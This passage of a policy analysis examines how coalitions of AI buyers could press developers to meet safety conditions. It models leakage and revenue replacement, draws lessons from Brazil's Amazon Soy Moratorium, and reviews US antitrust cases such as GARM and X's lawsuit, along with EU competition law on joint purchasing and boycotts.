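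A developer could get around the condition by writing a list so lenient that no model would ever meet it. The evaluator could publish its opinion of the list, and members could compare it with other developers' lists, but they would find it hard to say exactly how strict a list should be. A strict list could also put a developer at a serious disadvantage, because withdrawing its best internal model would slow its research while its rivals carry on. Developers will therefore probably resist this condition more than the other three. A new coalition might do better to ask for the first three and add this one when it has more members.

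## When other buyers or suppliers take up the trade

A developer that rejects a coalition's conditions loses little if other customers quickly replace the members. Leakage is the part of a coalition's effect that outside buyers or suppliers undo by taking up the trade. It can happen in three ways.

Buyers outside the coalition can take the computing capacity that members give up. When a bank stops using a model, the computers that served the bank can serve an insurer the next day.

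Members' competitors can gain by using suppliers that the coalition rejects. Suppose two firms sell customer-service software, and one joins a coalition whose condition raises the price it pays for AI by 10%. If AI makes up a third of its costs, its total costs rise by about 3%, and its competitor can undercut it. Some of its customers then move to the competitor, and the AI work for them goes back to the rejected developer.

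A supplier can also steer its compliant output to members and sell the rest unchanged, which regulators of electricity markets call resource shuffling. A power company with a dam and a coal plant might sell a mixture of both to two cities. If one city insists on clean power, the company can assign it the dam's output and send the coal plant's output to the other. Both plants run as before. A developer could do the same if a coalition asked for models to run only in data centres with audited security. If two of its ten data centres would already pass, it could move the members' work into those two and leave the other eight as they were, so a thief could still steal the weights from any of the eight.

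### How much of a cut leaks away

When a coalition cuts its purchases, the price falls, so suppliers produce less and outside buyers buy more. If the price falls by 1%, output falls by *e_s* percent, where *e_s* is the elasticity of supply, and outsiders' purchases rise by *e_d* percent, where *e_d* is the elasticity of outside demand.

Suppose total output is *Q*, the coalition buys one unit less, and the price falls by *x* per cent. Suppliers cut output by *e_s·x·Q* / 100. If the coalition is small, outsiders buy nearly all of the output, so their purchases rise by about *e_d·x·Q* / 100. The price stops falling when the two responses together make up for the missing unit:

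(*e_s* + *e_d*)·*x·Q* / 100 = 1

Output therefore falls by

*e_s* / (*e_s* + *e_d*)

and the rest of the cut leaks to outsiders. If *e_s* is 0.5 and *e_d* is 1.5, output falls by a quarter of a unit and 75% leaks. In a market of 100 units, a coalition that bought 4 fewer would lower the price by 2%. Suppliers would produce 1 unit less, and outsiders would buy 3 more.

The leakage figure understates the suppliers' loss in this example, because they now sell everything 2% cheaper. Their revenue falls by about 3%, so they recover only a quarter of what the coalition withdrew. But an AI developer negotiates many of its contracts one by one, so it can recover much more by offering discounts only to new customers.

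### What replacement does to the threshold

The earlier formula for the share of revenue a coalition needs assumed that the developer replaces none of what it loses. Let *r* be the replacement rate, the fraction of withdrawn revenue that the developer recovers from other buyers. The developer then loses only 1 − *r* of each dollar the members withdraw, and the threshold becomes

*s* ≥ *C* / (*p·m·R*·(1 − *r*))

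The hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue had a threshold of 4%. If it can recover 80% of the lost revenue from other buyers, the threshold rises to 20%.

| Revenue recovered from others | Share of revenue needed | Spending needed | Buyers needed at $7 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $2 billion | 286 |
| 50% | 8% | $4 billion | 572 |
| 80% | 20% | $10 billion | 1,429 |
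| 90% | 40% | $20 billion | 2,858 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since a coalition that accounts for 40% of the revenue would leave fewer outside buyers to replace it. The speed of replacement matters too. A developer that finds no new customers for six months and then replaces everyone recovers only half of the first year's loss.

Scarce computing capacity makes replacement faster and more complete. A developer cannot build data centres in a few weeks, so in the short run *e_s* is close to zero and, by the formula, almost the whole cut leaks. If customers are already waiting at the current price, the developer doesn't need to offer them a discount. Anthropic, which was short of computing capacity at times in 2026, could probably have replaced a few departing customers quickly.

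A capacity shortage can make a coalition fail even if its members find a better supplier. If that supplier is also short of capacity, it can serve them only by turning away or slowing down some existing customers, and some of those will go to the developer the members have just left. A coalition would do better to make its demands soon after a developer opens a large new data centre and needs customers to fill it.

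Cheap open-weight models give buyers an alternative to the leading developers. If a coalition persuades all three leading developers to accept a condition, their prices may rise as a result. Buyers outside the coalition who care mainly about price could then switch to an open-weight model, which its developer cannot recall if it proves dangerous. Buyers who need the most capable models will stay, so mostly routine work would move. This matters less if the condition targets dangers that only the most capable models pose.

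### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

For almost twenty years, a coalition of soy traders in Brazil tested whether buyers could limit deforestation despite leakage. In May 2006 Greenpeace linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to deforestation in the Amazon. That July, two trade associations responded with a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land there (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*). Their members bought about 90% of the region's soy. The associations kept renewing the ban and made it indefinite in 2016. The final version excluded soy from any land cleared after July 2008, even if the farmer had cleared it legally.

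A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the monitoring. Each year it commissioned maps of the region's soy fields. In municipalities with more than about 5,000 hectares of soy, it compared new fields with the government's satellite records of deforestation. Where the two overlapped, it used the public land registry and field visits to identify the farm, then added it to a list that traders had to check before buying.

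Before the moratorium, about 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest, and afterwards about 1% did, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). But the government was also tightening its own controls. To separate the two effects, Heilmayr's team compared deforestation before and after 2006, in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, and on land that was and was not suitable for soy. They estimated that the moratorium reduced deforestation on soy-suitable land by 35%, which saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in ten years, plus or minus 9,000. They found no significant effect in places that the working group did not monitor and where farms were not in the land registry.

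The traders rejected soy grown on newly cleared forest, and farmers had a cheap alternative in land that was already clear. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) puts the suitable area of such land at 9.7 to 15 million hectares. Farmers more than tripled the Amazon's soy area with little direct clearing of forest. This must have limited leakage, because buyers everywhere could still get plenty of soy. An AI developer that has to delay a release has no such easy way to keep its customers supplied.

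Researchers disagree about how much deforestation moved elsewhere. Heilmayr's team found no sign that farmers cleared more forest just across the border in the Cerrado or in unmonitored parts of the Amazon, but could not rule out effects further away. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil*, simulated the world's farm markets from 2011 to 2016. In their model, the moratorium prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing in the Amazon, but 53% of that moved elsewhere in Brazil and about 3% moved abroad, leaving a net reduction of 180,000 hectares. Leakage within Brazil was high because the municipalities where the traders had at least 75% of the market held only 10% of the country's forest. Little clearing moved abroad because American farmers grew the extra soy on existing farmland.

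The disagreement comes partly from the methods. A simulation spreads the effects of higher prices across the country by design, while a comparison of two regions misses any increase that affects both equally. Even if the simulation is right, nearly half of the moratorium's direct effect remained.

### How the moratorium ended

Soy farmers had long objected that the traders' rule was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land. In 2024 the state of Mato Grosso passed a law denying tax incentives to companies that committed to such rules, and other soy-growing states did the same. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a case in August 2025 after a complaint from a congressional committee.

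CADE's investigators regarded the moratorium as an anticompetitive agreement among rival buyers. They ordered the traders to stop sharing sensitive information, such as where soy came from and how much each company bought, and to end the audits and lists. The order would have ended the monitoring, and Heilmayr's team had found that deforestation fell most where the working group monitored farms that were also in the land registry. A judge blocked the order within about a week, according to The Cattle Site's *Brazil judge blocks suspension of Amazon soy pact*. At the end of September, CADE upheld the order but postponed it to 1 January 2026. In November, in *ADI 7774 TPI / MT* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended all related court and administrative cases.

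The tax laws did more damage. A trader that stayed in the moratorium would have paid more tax than a competitor that left, so the states had strengthened the second route of leakage. The major traders withdrew in January 2026. Abiove, an association of soy processors that had helped found the moratorium, said companies could still stay if they gave up the tax breaks. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reported that by July no company was listed as a signatory.

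On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and ordered CADE to close its cases, according to *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (Richter, 2026). Six judges agreed, while three thought CADE should decide whether the agreement was lawful. But the court let the states keep their tax laws. Justice Flávio Dino reasoned that companies may choose whom they buy from and governments may choose whom they subsidise. *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições* (Macia, 2026) adds that the states must wait 90 days or until the following year, depending on the case, before withdrawing a benefit.

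The ruling has made the moratorium lawful, but its members have not returned. Abiove welcomed the decision but referred to the moratorium in the past tense, and Mato Grosso's soy farmers promised to fight any replacement, as Sá Pessoa (2026) reported in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*. Rausch and colleagues expect the moratorium's end to cause 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error nearly half that large. The environmental group WWF helped fund their research, and its Brazilian branch took part in the court case.

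### Ways to reduce leakage

A coalition can recruit the largest buyers first, which increases its share of purchases and removes the customers most able to replace it. In the elasticity formula, *e_d* has to be multiplied by the outsiders' share of purchases. With the same elasticities as before, a coalition that makes 90% of purchases would reduce output by 77% of any small cut in its purchases, compared with 25% for a tiny coalition. The threshold also falls: if recruiting large buyers lowered the hypothetical developer's replacement rate from 80% to 40%, the coalition would need to account for 6.7% of the developer's revenue instead of 20%.

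But the largest buyers of AI include cloud companies that invest in the developers and compete with them, and these companies may not want to join. A coalition that depends on a few large companies is also easy to attack. Brazil's traders had 90% of the Amazon market, and most of them left together after a few states changed their tax rules.

Members can also require their own suppliers to comply. Otherwise, a bank that has stopped buying from a developer may still use its models through a software company. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* describes what happened when Brazilian meat-packers checked only the ranches they bought from directly. Those ranches cleared less forest, but many also resold cattle from ranches that broke the rules, and the meat-packers' promises had little effect on deforestation overall. A bank could write the coalition's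 condition into its software contracts, but the software company might use a compliant model for the bank and the rejected one for everyone else. It also has little reason to change its whole business for one customer.

Buyers can counter resource shuffling by setting conditions for the whole company instead of the product. Rausch and colleagues recommend that any successor to the moratorium judge whole farms, so that a farmer cannot sell soy from old fields to strict buyers and soy from new fields to others. In their simulations of future import rules, Villoria's team assumed that traders would make their entire supply chain comply, because keeping two kinds of soy apart requires separate tracing and certification. An AI developer can separate its customers far more cheaply, since it already sells versions of the same model with different safeguards. Shuffling is therefore likely to be a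 bigger problem in AI than in soy.

A company-wide condition costs the developer more, so the coalition has to be larger. If securing each of the eight weak data centres cost $100 million a year, the hypothetical developer would pay $800 million. The threshold would be 6.4% if the developer recovered none of its lost revenue and 32% if it recovered 80%. Low leakage also doesn't prove that a commitment worked. Indonesian palm oil companies usually applied their promises to all their operations, which probably kept leakage low. But *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance but no additionality* found little evidence that the promises had prevented any deforestation.

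Finally, a coalition can try to turn its condition into law, which would bind outside buyers and members' competitors in the same country. Villoria's team simulated a rule under which every company that exports Brazilian soy to the European Union had to stop buying from newly cleared land anywhere in Brazil. In the simulation, the rule saved 419,000 hectares of Brazilian forest, more than twice as much as the moratorium, even after 43% of the direct effect was lost to leakage within Brazil. The European Union also has less influence over exporters than it once did. Its share of Brazil's soy exports fell from 18% in 2011 to 9% in 2017, while China's rose to 82%. A safety law in one country would face the same difficulty if most growth in AI sales came from elsewhere.

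A law may also be weaker than the promise it replaces. Brazil's soy industry has proposed better enforcement of the existing forest law as an alternative to the moratorium, but that law allows some clearing and lets many offenders come into compliance later. Members of an AI coalition should therefore keep their own condition in force until a law at least as strict takes effect.

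## US antitrust law and joint demands by buyers

A US company may stop buying from an AI developer for almost any reason, including the developer's safety record. If several companies agree to stop together, their agreement is a group boycott under US antitrust law, which means that separate firms have agreed not to deal with another firm or to deal with it only on set terms. Courts would probably uphold most kinds of buyer coalition for AI safety, but a hostile developer could make even a lawful coalition very expensive to run.

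### How courts judge agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints.

The plaintiff must first prove an agreement. If fifty companies each drop a developer after reading the same bad news, they have not broken the law, even if each expected the others to leave. A coalition that collects signatures on a pledge gives the plaintiff written proof of an agreement. An assurance contract is especially clear evidence because it makes each member's promise depend on the others'.

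Courts then judge the agreement in one of two ways. They condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing among competitors, "per se", meaning without asking what harm they did or why the parties made them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or reducing output. The defendants can reply that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases.

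Courts condemn some group boycotts outright and judge others under the rule of reason. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference in Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled one member, Pacific, without an explanation or a hearing, and Pacific sued. The Court observed that the boycotts it had condemned outright generally involved firms trying to disadvantage their competitors, often by cutting them off from something they needed. The firms frequently dominated their market and had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient. Pacific had not shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled anything essential, so the rule of reason applied. The Court also spoke well of buying cooperatives in general, because they help small shops compete with large ones.

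An ordinary coalition of AI buyers has few of the features that lead courts to condemn a boycott outright. A bank and a hospital do not compete with OpenAI, and members who supply 4% of its revenue do not dominate the market. But Google competes with OpenAI, so a boycott of OpenAI that Google helped to organise would look much more like the kind courts condemn outright. Coalitions therefore have a strong reason to exclude cloud companies that sell their own models.

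In NYNEX v. Discon (1998), Justice Breyer wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that a boycott can be automatically illegal only if it involves an agreement among direct competitors. This limit would help a coalition with members from many industries. A plaintiff could still argue that a bank and a hospital compete as buyers of the same AI services, even though they don't compete for customers.

### Safety as a defence

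The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so defendants could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

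A buyer coalition could argue that its joint demand helps the market work, since buyers cannot choose a safer developer without reliable evidence about developers' safety. It could not defend the demand by arguing that competition makes AI developers careless, although many people who worry about AI safety believe this.

FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986) gives that argument some support. Dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted the X-rays to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists said that insurers might make dangerous decisions based on X-rays alone. The Court rejected this too, because the dentists were withholding information that their customers wanted. By contrast, a coalition that asks developers for incident reports and access for evaluators wants to give customers more information.

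However, the dentists lost even without a full study of their market power, because the evidence showed that insurers in some places had been unable to get X-rays. A small coalition could lose in the same way if its agreement visibly reduced what developers sell. Buyers could defend a demand for access by evaluators much more easily than a demand that a developer hold back every new model for sixty days.

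Making the same demand of several developers creates a particular antitrust risk. An organiser that wants developers to delay their models might assure each one that its rivals will delay too. Toys "R" Us did something similar in the 1990s, when it persuaded toy makers to withhold popular products from discount warehouse clubs and assured each that its competitors would do the same. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had organised an illegal agreement among the toy makers. AI developers that delayed their models because of a coalition's assurances could be accused of making the same kind of agreement, and they could not defend it by arguing that competition was unsafe.

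### Political boycotts

The First Amendment protects some boycotts. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. The merchants sued, and a state court awarded them about $1.25 million. In NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), the Supreme Court overturned the award because the First Amendment protects peaceful boycotts that seek political change.

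The Court refused the same protection to a group of lawyers in FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990). In 1983 about 100 lawyers who regularly represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C. stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean better representation, which may well have been true. But because they were competitors demanding a higher price for themselves, the Court held their boycott illegal without weighing its possible benefits.

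AI buyers would fall somewhere between the two groups, because they would be asking for something that benefits the public, but as companies bargaining over a product they use. A court would probably treat most of them as customers protecting their own interests, so a coalition shouldn't rely on the First Amendment.

Members can lobby together for a safety law with much less risk, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint lobbying. This protection would not extend to a boycott meant to force the law through. The Court condemned the Washington lawyers' boycott even though they too wanted new legislation.

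### GARM and the advertisers' boycott

GARM, the advertisers' alliance, is the closest precedent for an AI coalition, because its members were customers who wanted a few large technology companies to act more safely. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) founded it in 2019, after a gunman live-streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. GARM had two full-time staff, although the WFA represents most of the world's marketing spending, according to Webster (2024), in *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*.

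The early categories in GARM's brand safety floor, such as online piracy and spam, caused little argument. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary of the US government's allegations, the list later grew to include some treatments of "debated sensitive social issues" and, in June 2022, misinformation.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In a GARM survey from around that time, more than 80% of ad buyers called the change of ownership a serious issue. X says that 18 GARM members stopped advertising and dozens more cut their spending.

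The two sides disagree about whether GARM's members had agreed to withhold advertising. X Corp.'s *Plaintiff X Corporation's Response to Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2025) alleges that joining GARM meant promising to withhold advertising from platforms that broke its standards. It cites an email in which the Danish energy company Ørsted told GARM that it had stopped advertising "[b]ased on your recommendations". According to MediaPost's *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit*, the defendants replied that no such rules existed. In another email in the case, which supports the defendants, GARM's head, Rob Rakowitz, told a member that advertising decisions were "completely within the sphere of each member".

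### X's lawsuit

X sued the WFA and several advertisers in August 2024. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026 because X had not shown antitrust injury, the kind of harm that competition law exists to prevent. Every private antitrust plaintiff has to show it. For example, a shop that loses customers to a better shop has no antitrust claim because competition caused the loss.

Boyle considered two ways in which the alleged boycott might have harmed competition, which Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content...* quotes at length:

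- **Competition among platforms.** The boycott could have helped a rival of X to dominate the market. But X did not allege that any rival had asked for it, although one of the defendants, Pinterest, also sells advertising.
- **Competition among buyers.** In a 1914 case, lumber retailers had blacklisted wholesalers who sold directly to the public. The retailers stood between the wholesalers and those customers. GARM did not stand between X and the advertisers, because it consisted of advertisers.

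The judge concluded that the only harm to X was that its customers "collectively chose X's competitors over X" (quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented Tyson Foods). The appeal depends largely on the word "collectively", because X says that these customers agreed to leave, whereas customers leaving one by one is ordinary competition.

Boyle refused to let X rewrite its complaint and dismissed most of the claims with prejudice, which prevents X from filing them again. She dismissed the claims against several foreign defendants without prejudice because her court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First-Quarter Update* (2026). X then appealed to the Fifth Circuit, as MediaPost's *Musk Appeals Dismissal Of Ad Boycott Suit Against WFA, Others* reported. The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk's advertising boycott lawsuit against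 X's former sponsors* incorrectly reported that Boyle had also denied X the right to appeal.

On 29 July X and the WFA settled, and the federation promised not to revive GARM or create a similar programme, according to Sriram (2026), in *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*. X continued its appeal against ten advertisers, No. 26-10394, which was still open in November. The Justice Department sided with X in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

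### Two arguments about the injury

The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, told the Fifth Circuit that Boyle had mixed up two questions. It said that a court testing for antitrust injury should assume the boycott was illegal and ask whether the plaintiff's loss came from the part of it that reduced competition. The institute believes X passes this test because it alleges that powerful buyers combined to stop it from competing for their business. The institute takes no position on the second question, whether the boycott actually reduced competition.

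Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, goes further and supports X. Yun argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a supplier or customer, they harm that trading partner directly, so X does not need to show that one of its competitors took part. Yun cites the cases about the engineers, the dentists and the Washington lawyers.

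Government agencies brought all three of those cases, and agencies do not have to show antitrust injury, so the cases help X less than they seem to. A private case, Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar (1948), supports Yun better. The Supreme Court allowed farmers to sue sugar refiners who had agreed on the price they would pay for beets, so a seller can evidently suffer antitrust injury when its customers combine against it.

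Yun and the institute therefore seem to be right about the injury, but X could still lose. The refiners agreed to pay less for the same beets, whereas the advertisers allegedly refused to pay for a product they thought had become worse. X would have to show that the boycott harmed competition as well as X itself.

If the Fifth Circuit accepts Boyle's reasoning, an AI developer that loses customers to a coalition will find it very hard to win damages in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, the states the court covers. If the court adopts the institute's approach, more of these cases will survive the early stages, and coalitions will have to pay more to defend them. A developer could also sue elsewhere in the country, where the ruling would not bind the courts.

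### The case against the advertising agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, pursued the agencies that buy advertising space for brands. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding on a common safety floor through GARM and an American trade association. The agencies settled the same day without admitting liability. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in 2025 as part of their merger. The FTC announced that Havas, the last of the six largest agencies, later accepted one as well.

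Advertising agencies compete for clients partly by offering better or cheaper ways to keep advertisements away from bad content. The FTC alleged that the agencies stopped competing on this part of their service when they agreed on a single minimum standard, and that advertisers lost the chance to choose standards suited to their own brands. This theory doesn't depend on any harm to X. Proskauer quotes a trade association official, cited in the complaint, who said that on safety, agencies "have to put competition aside".

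No court has tested this theory. A judge approved the settlements, but the agencies never contested the allegations. They could have argued that a floor still let each agency offer stricter protection, so some competition on safety remained.

The orders last ten years, with an outside monitor for the first five. They prohibit the agencies from agreeing with one another to restrict business with publishers because of the publishers' news or political content. They also prohibit lists that exclude publishers for their political viewpoints, unless an advertiser expressly requests such a list for its own use.

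Consultancies, cloud resellers and software companies are in a similar position in the AI market because they choose or recommend models for their clients. If several of them agreed on a minimum safety standard for those models, the FTC could argue that they had stopped competing on safety. If the FTC treated them as it did the advertising companies in its orders, a client could still tell its own consultant which developers to avoid.

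The FTC's orders mention misinformation, political bias and diversity policies, which suggests that safety conditions should avoid these subjects. A coalition that asked developers to control what their models say about politics would attract scrutiny from the officials who pursued the agencies. Conditions on monitoring software or protecting model weights from theft are less likely to do so.

### Letters from state attorneys general

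State officials have used similar arguments against climate groups. In August 2025, Iowa's attorney general and 22 other Republican attorneys general wrote to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate goals (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2025). Nearly 135 financial institutions had committed to set targets under SBTi's new standard, which requires them to plan an end to new finance and insurance for fossil fuels. The attorneys general said these commitments might be an illegal boycott and an illegal agreement to limit output. They demanded SBTi's communications with its members about the commitments and the standard. Attorneys general have also sent letters to groups working on plastics.

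A month earlier, Florida's attorney general had announced subpoenas to SBTi and to CDP, the non-profit that collects data from RE100's members. In *State AG Attacks on Climate Alliances Still Lack Coherent Antitrust Theories*, Cynthia Hanawalt, who directs climate and business law at Columbia Law School's Sabin Center, calls the legal theories behind the Florida investigation and the letter incoherent. She argues that the ban on limiting output applies to goods and services, and that a company can cut its emissions without selling less. She also argues that SBTi does not compete with the banks it advises, and that banks have a good business reason to avoid fossil fuel projects that may lose money.

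Hanawalt's argument about emissions is convincing, but it addresses only part of the letter. The letter also complains that institutions are withholding loans and insurance, which are services. These institutions compete with one another, and Hanawalt admits that a climate alliance can resemble a conspiracy in which competitors coordinate through a central organisation. The attorneys general would still have to prove that the banks agreed among themselves, since each may simply have adopted the same published standard.

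### The cost of being sued

A group can close after being sued even if it has not broken the law. The WFA closed GARM within days of X's lawsuit, citing the group's limited resources. A congressional investigation had already taken up much of Rakowitz's time. The court took almost twenty months to dismiss X's case, and some members settled with X before then. Even after winning in the trial court, the WFA promised not to rebuild GARM. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Musk, argues that the suit achieved its purpose even though it failed in court, and the order of events supports this.

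An investigation alone can drive members out of a coalition. The attorneys general reminded SBTi that an alliance of insurers had suffered "an exodus of members" after the attorneys general asked for the alliance's documents.

Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses plus their legal fees, while defendants who win normally pay their own lawyers. Each member of an illegal agreement is also liable for the whole amount. In the earlier coalition, 286 buyers each spend $7 million a year with a developer. If they all left for a year and the developer replaced none of the revenue, it would lose about $1 billion in profit and could claim $3 billion, in theory all from one member.

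Even a 1% risk of such a judgment would give each member an expected cost of about $105,000, if the members had agreed to split any damages equally. In the first example of free-riding, this would raise the cost of joining from $200,000 to $305,000, before legal fees.

Musk also controls the company that develops the Grok models, so a coalition that refused to buy them would face the same opponent as GARM did.

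### Four designs, from safest to riskiest

The coalition designs that would put the most pressure on a developer also carry the most legal risk. This ranking assumes that no coalition member competes with the developers and that the members together make up a small share of the market.

| Design | What the members agree | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Nothing, since each buyer decides alone | Low |
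| Shared auditor | To share the cost of inspecting developers | Fairly low |
| Joint negotiation | To let one negotiator seek terms for all | Moderate |
| Joint pledge to refuse | Not to buy from developers that fail a condition | High |

The safest option is for an independent body to publish a standard and let each buyer decide privately whether to use it, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Calling the standard voluntary isn't enough, as GARM found. Members should avoid surveys of who plans to stop buying from a developer, and the body should not recommend that anyone do so.

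The body should also keep developers and their investors off its committees. In American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable after an executive of a leading maker of boiler safety devices used a position on its committee to cast doubt on a smaller rival's product. A 2004 law lets an organisation that develops standards through an open and balanced process limit private plaintiffs to their actual losses if it notifies the government in advance. That protection does not cover the companies that take part.

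However, this design loses most of the advantages of a coalition. Because the buyers have promised each other nothing, a developer has little reason to fear them, and each buyer can still leave the work to the others.

**A shared auditor** involves an agreement, but it has the obvious benefit that members pay for one thorough inspection instead of many superficial ones, much as the stationery shops shared a warehouse. The antitrust risk is fairly low if the auditor reports facts, each member draws its own conclusions, and members remain free to hire other auditors.

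Antitrust risk rises sharply if coalition members agree to buy only from developers that pass a safety assessment. In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to give its burner a safety seal, and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court treated this as a boycott that courts could condemn outright. The association's members included the manufacturer's competitors, which is a reason to keep AI developers out of the coalition.

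**Joint negotiation** is riskier because the buyers deal with the seller as a group, though many buying groups do this lawfully. US agencies used to tell healthcare providers that they would not normally challenge a joint purchasing group if it bought less than 35% of a product's total sales and the joint purchases cost less than 20% of each competing member's revenue. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it suggests that a coalition with 4% of the market would not raise much concern.

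The negotiator should discuss only the safety condition and leave prices to each member, because the sugar refiners' agreement on price was illegal. Even a joint offer to pay more for a safer model would be an agreement on price. Members should stay free to reject the terms or to buy from a developer that refuses them. If the negotiator threatens that every member will leave, the group has made a joint pledge to refuse to buy.

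**A joint pledge to refuse to buy** is riskiest because it is by definition a group boycott. The deposits and penalties that make the threat credible to a developer also help a plaintiff prove the agreement. A promise to move only 10% of each member's spending would reduce the possible damages by about 90%, but the members would still be withholding business together.

Such a pledge might well be lawful. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and a small group of customers seeking better safety evidence would have a good defence. But the developer has an obvious reason to sue, and the members could spend years and millions of dollars before a court accepted that defence. Organisers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the plan. Given the department's support for X, its answer may be unfavourable, and a favourable one would not stop a state or a developer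 from suing.

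## Competition law in the EU and the UK

European law is more lenient than US law towards buyers who jointly refuse a product because of how the supplier makes it. Companies can also defend an agreement that restricts competition by proving that its benefits outweigh the harm. For an AI safety condition, proving this would be harder than making the legal argument.

### Article 101 in two steps

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and looser forms of coordination, so a pledge can fall under it even if nobody signs it. The European Commission and national authorities enforce it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), known as the Horizontal Guidelines, set out the rules for cooperation between competitors.

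The first step is to decide whether an agreement restricts competition. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are restrictions "by object", so the Commission does not have to examine their effects. Other agreements restrict competition only if they noticeably worsen prices, output, quality, variety or innovation.

In the second step, a restrictive agreement is still lawful if the companies can prove four things:

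- The agreement brings real improvements, such as better products.
- Each restriction is necessary for those improvements.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.
- Enough competition remains.

One of the Commission's hypothetical examples passes both steps. All washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, which make up 35% of sales. People who would have bought those models must pay at least €40 to €70 more, but the average buyer recovers this within two years through lower electricity and water bills.

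Companies that fail both steps risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Anyone they harmed can sue, but EU law compensates only actual losses, with interest, and does not triple them as US law does.

### Buying together

In genuine joint purchasing, a negotiator openly deals with the supplier for the members, whereas buyers in a cartel agree on terms among themselves and then each deal with the supplier alone. The Commission treats a buyer cartel as a restriction by object, however small it is. In its example, five phone recyclers with 12% of the market break the law by agreeing on a maximum price for used phones. In an older count, the Competition Law Association found seven Commission decisions against buyer cartels in twenty years, with fines of up to €799 million.

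For AI buyers, this reverses part of the US ranking of coalition designs by legal risk. Members who agree on contract terms and then negotiate separately may face more legal risk in Europe than members who send one negotiator. Members who read the same published standard but agree on nothing are safe in both the US and Europe.

An agreement not to buy from particular suppliers is generally not a restriction by object if the buyers' reason is the product's characteristics, how the supplier makes it or the supplier's working conditions. A refusal to buy from developers that keep out independent evaluators seems to fit this description. The Commission would still examine the boycott's effects, but it would not presume that the boycott was illegal.

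Those effects are unlikely to be a problem if the members' combined share is no more than 15% both in the market where they buy and in any market where they sell. The first limit should be easy to meet, because the size of the buying market depends on who else the supplier could sell to, and an AI developer can sell to almost any business. The second limit is harder to meet if the members compete with one another. Four banks that hold 60% of a country's current accounts would exceed it even if they bought very little AI.

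Exceeding 15% leads to closer examination but does not make the agreement illegal. In July 2025 the Commission accepted a plan by a group of carmakers to negotiate patent licences together. Mondaq's *First informal guidance letters on sustainability-related agreements* explains that their share of the car market was above 15%, but the licences cost very little compared with a car. Banks could make the same argument as long as AI remains a small part of their costs.

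Joint purchasers may threaten to stop buying. In another of the Commission's examples, seven retail chains temporarily stop ordering some of a manufacturer's biscuits and juices until it agrees to a rebate. The Commission sees this as ordinary bargaining, partly because shoppers can still buy substitutes.

### The safe harbour for standards

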